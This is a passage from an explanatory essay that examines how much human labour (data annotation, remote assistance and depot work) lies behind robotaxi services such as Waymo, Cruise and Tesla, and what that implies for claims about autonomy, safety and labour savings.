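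Software is reducing the hours people spend labelling each scene, but total hours fall only if the number of scenes grows too slowly to offset the savings. If software saves 80% of the time per scene, a company has to label five times as many scenes to keep its annotators equally busy.

That could happen. Teams that could annotate only 20% of their data would have five times as much work if they labelled everything. But a team that chooses its data well has already picked the most useful scenes, and it may not want to pay to label the rest, such as thousands more pictures of an empty motorway.

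Casilli thinks the total amount of micro-work will keep growing. In *The More AI Progresses, the Greater the Need for Human Labor* (Casilli, 2024), he told the German journal *Soziopolis* that he saw no end in sight for micro-work because AI systems can't train and test themselves. His example was ChatGPT, which still depended on people in Kenya and elsewhere to train and moderate it after its release.

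His reason supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If AI can't train and test itself, people will have to do some of the work, but they might do less of it every year. The premise has also become less true. *VESPA* and *Drones as Annotators* both use software to make labels that other software can learn from, without human labels for those scenes.

Content moderation is a useful comparison, because Tubaro and colleagues wrote in 2020 that software could take over only a small part of it. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that a video service used AI models to cut human labelling by 27%, 52% and 85% for three types of content problem. To need as many human labellers as before, the service would have to label about 1.4, 2.1 and 6.7 times as many videos. The service's growth could easily offset the 27% cut, but offsetting the 85% cut would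 be much harder. The service also had a strong reason to keep automating, because labelling a video with a model on its own computers cost about 7% as much as paying a person.

Casilli could still be right about AI as a whole. He was talking about chatbots, voice assistants and many other products, and work on new products could more than replace the work that disappears elsewhere. He says the market for micro-work has exploded, and points to the growing number of platforms and subcontractors, but more platforms don't necessarily mean more hours of work. *The micro-workers behind artificial intelligence* (Torres-Cierpe, Tubaro and Casilli, 2026) still describes micro-workers as co-producers of AI's value, which could be true whether their numbers are rising or falling.

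In the automotive industry, the hours people spend drawing boxes around clearly visible vehicles have probably fallen, or soon will. Checking labels and labelling difficult scenes may replace some of those hours. None of these studies measures total labelling hours, so the claim that the total has held steady or grown remains unproven.

### Is it still low-paid, outsourced work?

The pay doesn't seem to have improved much. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed data scientists and engineers, one of whom said that annotation is low-paid work and can't attract experts in the field. Companies hired people without specialist knowledge and trained them at length, then lost many and had to start again. Some outsourced the work to save money, then paid for expensive corrections. One interviewee estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling the data properly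 would have.

In theory, wages should rise as software takes over the easy images, because the remaining ones need more skill and mistakes in them are more serious. Schmidt's findings cast doubt on this, since pay stayed low even on the platforms that trained workers for harder tasks. He also warned that any task a worker had specialised in might soon go to software or to a poorer worker.

Outsourcing is less widespread than low pay. Tesla brought its labelling in-house, and Aurora has its own team of professionals. Both companies needed human labour for their cars, but an employee on an hourly wage isn't a micro-worker in Tubaro and Casilli's sense. The need for people to label driving data has therefore lasted better than the need for micro-work.

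## What does this labour imply for claims about self-driving progress?

People who say that self-driving cars "work" may be making any of four claims:

- The car drives with nobody at the wheel.
- It drives safely.
- The service runs without human labour.
- Automation reduces the total amount of labour.

Tubaro and Casilli's finding affects the two claims about labour. A company that paid people to label its training data can't truthfully say that its service took no human work, and anyone who says that automation saves labour has to subtract the annotators' hours from the drivers' hours saved. But the finding has little bearing on whether the car drives itself or drives safely.

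To show that a car doesn't drive itself, you would have to show that somebody is driving it now. Annotators may have drawn boxes around thousands of people like the pedestrian half hidden behind the van, but they would have done so long before the car reached her street. When the car brakes, its network computes *f*(*x*) from the camera image, and no annotator is involved. Similarly, the instructor who taught a new driver isn't driving when the pupil goes out alone.

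Bad labels can make a car dangerous, but we can't judge the labels' quality by the amount of human labelling. It is more useful to look at how often the cars crash.

### Waymo's record

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In September 2026 it opened its service to the public in three more cities, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Nobody sits at the wheel, so the first claim is true for these cars on these streets.

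Uber and Motional have also removed the safety drivers from their robotaxis in Las Vegas, according to a Bloomberg report from early December 2026 cited by AIAIAI.FYI's news aggregator, *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in similar conditions. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, it reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

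Waymo published these figures itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed far less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the older miles may not describe today's cars. That is a good reason not to treat the 82% figure as fixed, but the cars would have to be much worse now to have lost such a large advantage.

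### Closed lanes on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. The department called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the country. It had allowed them in only five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second pause of the year, as Waymo had also stopped its freeway rides after similar incidents in May. It recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026), and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July.

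Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that didn't stay stopped when police gave hand signals. The recall notice for the closed lanes lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). A few days after the update, three cars still drove into coned-off lanes.

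Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

The ban is consistent with the crash figures. An average over 270 million miles can look very good even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly. A car could drive into freeway roadworks and kill someone without changing the average much. The claim that Waymo drives safely is therefore well supported overall, but not for freeway roadworks. The claim that nobody is at the wheel doesn't hold on freeways for now, since Waymo only tests there with specialists in the driver's seat.

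None of these reports blames the annotators. But developers often want more labelled examples of awkward scenes, such as those with cones or hand signals, so fixing the problem may well create more annotation work.

### Help from a control centre

When an autonomous vehicle can't resolve a situation, it can send a request for advice to a person in a control centre. This remote assistance is human labour too, and unlike annotation it happens during the ride.

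Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. The agents answer questions from the software, which can accept or reject their advice, but they don't watch the cars continuously. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

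These figures let us work out how much of the agents' time each mile takes:

70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 hours a week

11,760 hours ÷ 4 million miles ≈ 10.6 seconds per mile

A human driver who averages 20 miles an hour spends 180 seconds on each mile. If Waymo's cars average about the same speed and each agent helps one car at a time, agents working without breaks could help for at most about 6% of the driving time, which is too little for them to be secretly driving the fleet.

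This ceiling is useful because the companies won't publish the real number. Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven autonomous vehicle companies in February 2026, and all of them refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

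The implication depends on the kind of help. A car that asks whether a lane is open and then steers itself is still driving, though it might not have finished the trip alone. It isn't driving itself while someone steers it from a desk. At Waymo, only a response team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Markey that its staff can take control remotely and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. According to a CNBC report cited by AIAIAI.FYI, Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company's Cybercabs get stuck and staff drive them remotely.

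Remote help can also make a car less safe. The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

In a crash, though, remote staff are usually too slow to make a difference. Fortune (2024) describes how a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman 20 feet in San Francisco. By the time a three-second video reached Cruise's agents in Arizona, the car had misjudged the collision and begun to pull over with her underneath. A low crash rate is therefore mostly evidence about the software rather than the remote staff.

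### What Cruise's figures mean

Cruise has the most detailed figures on remote assistance, but they are easy to misread. In November 2023, after Cruise had halted its driverless cars, the New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles (quoted on the Italian mailing list Nexa, 2023).

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time (Gizmodo Australia, 2023). According to Teslarati, he said that the newspaper's figure measured how often the cars opened a session, and that they resolved many of these sessions before a person looked. Cruise employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

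These numbers are more consistent than they look. An assistant responsible for 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time would be busy for 80% of a shift. The figure of 1.5 workers per car seems to include all operations staff across all shifts, including people who did other jobs.

At 40 hours a week each, Cruise's 1.5 workers per car put in 60 hours a week, as much as a taxi driver working very long shifts. Cruise had only about 400 cars and was running an experimental service, so a larger fleet might need far fewer people per car. But in 2023 Cruise may not have been saving any labour, even before counting the annotators.

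### Work at the depot

Robotaxis also need people when they aren't carrying passengers. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) is an interview with an anonymous worker employed by Transdev, an outside contractor, at Waymo's depots in San Francisco. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) summarises the interview in French. While the cars charged, workers cleaned the sensors and seats, checked for faults and made sure that software updates had downloaded. They also copied data from the cars onto external storage, so they may have been helping to supply data for the next round of training.

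Much of the technical work consisted of switching a car off and back on 30 minutes later. Cars often blocked each other at the depot entrance. The worker said the policy was to let the cars sort it out, since they would never learn if people kept stepping in, but that staff had to intervene when fifty cars were stuck and passers-by were shouting at them.

This is one person's account, in a magazine openly hostile to Waymo. The worker believed that an operator in the Philippines could take control of a stuck car, which conflicts with Waymo's description of remote assistance. Waymo is more likely to know how its control centres work, though it has a reason to play down foreign control. The account of the cleaning and charging is easier to believe, because the worker did it every day.

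Waymo's service therefore still involves human labour. Reimer told Sataua that he would call the driving highly automated rather than autonomous, because so many people are still involved out of sight.

### How much labour does a mile take?

It is harder to say whether automation saves labour, because the amounts needed for training and for operation change differently as a service grows. Developers can use the labels they already have for any number of miles, so the labelling work per mile falls, but remote assistance has to be available for every mile.

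In an invented example, a company uses one million hours of labelling to train its software, then keeps one remote helper on duty for every 20 cars. The cars average 20 miles an hour, so 20 of them cover 400 miles in an hour, and each mile takes 3,600 ÷ 400 = 9 seconds of the helper's time.

| Total distance driven | Labelling per mile | Remote help per mile | Human driver per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
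| 10 million miles | 6 minutes | 9 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 270 million miles | 13 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 minutes |

After 10 million miles, the annotators alone have spent twice as long on the project as human drivers would have spent driving. At about 21 million miles, labelling and remote help together have taken as much time as the driving would have. By 270 million miles, they average about 22 seconds a mile, roughly an eighth of a driver's time.

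Continued labelling would change the result. If every further 10 million miles required another 100,000 hours, labelling would always take at least 36 seconds per mile. If they required another million hours, it would stay at six minutes per mile, and the company would never save any labour however far its cars drove. The example also leaves out engineers and depot workers. Settling the question for Waymo would require figures for its labelling hours and depot staffing as well as the number of remote agents. It is also unclear whether the industry's labelling hours are falling.

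Evidence about drivers doesn't settle it either. Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo is pushing down its members' pay. That would suggest robotaxis are competing with human drivers, but drivers who earn less per trip may work longer hours in response.

### A forecast from 2020

Saying that a technology depends on hidden workers is different from saying that it doesn't really work, but the two claims are easy to confuse. The law professor Veena Dubal puts these ideas close together in *The Time Politics of Home-Based Digital Piecework* (2020), which compares Mechanical Turk workers with the women who sewed clothes at home for piece rates a century ago. Her example of invisible labour is collecting and labelling data for autonomous vehicles, and in the same passage she writes that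 engineers now expected fully autonomous vehicles to be "unavailable for half a century, if then".

Dubal's footnote gives little support for this forecast. It cites only a Volkswagen executive who said that such cars might "never happen", in an article about "Level 5" vehicles, which could drive anywhere in any conditions. Waymo's cars can't do that, so the forecast could still come true in this strict sense. But Dubal was contrasting it with predictions that self-driving cars would replace ride-hail and truck drivers by 2019, and a car doesn't have to drive everywhere to replace a ride-hail driver. Six years after her article, Waymo was giving half a million rides a week.

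Dubal doesn't derive the forecast from the hidden labour, and her argument about the workers doesn't depend on the forecast. She was right that debates about automation tend to overlook the people who prepare the data. Her claim that their labour "cannot be automated" has held up less well, now that software produces many labels.

### Cost and credit

Someone could accept that Waymo's cars drive themselves and still object that hiding the labour behind them gives a false picture of what they cost and who made them. Dubal cites two writers who make versions of this point. Lilly Irani argues that technology start-ups hide their workers because investors value technology companies more highly than labour companies. Astra Taylor uses the word "fauxtomation" for systems that seem to remove work but pass it to someone who is paid less or nothing.

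Some of the work doesn't appear in the accounts. A Mechanical Turk worker whom Dubal calls Janey made perhaps $5 an hour when there were tasks, but far less if she counted the time she spent looking for them. She sometimes woke at night to check for new ones. If annotators who label data for self-driving cars also spend unpaid time looking for tasks, a client that paid for one million hours of labelling may have taken up many more hours of their time.

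The effect of annotators' pay on the cost per mile depends on how many miles the cars drive. In the invented example, one million hours of annotation at $1.50 an hour, a typical rate for experienced annotators in 2018, cost 15 cents a mile over 10 million miles. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, almost five times as much, they would cost 73 cents a mile. Low pay could therefore make a young company look much closer to profit than it would be if it paid American wages. Over 270 million miles, the same hours would cost 0.6 cents a mile at the lower rate and 2.7 cents at the higher one, a difference passengers would hardly notice.

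Credit doesn't shrink with distance in this way. If a robotaxi brakes for a half-hidden pedestrian whom a human driver would have hit, the people who labelled its training images deserve part of the credit. Dubal complains that stories about automation attribute all the power to entrepreneurs and engineers.
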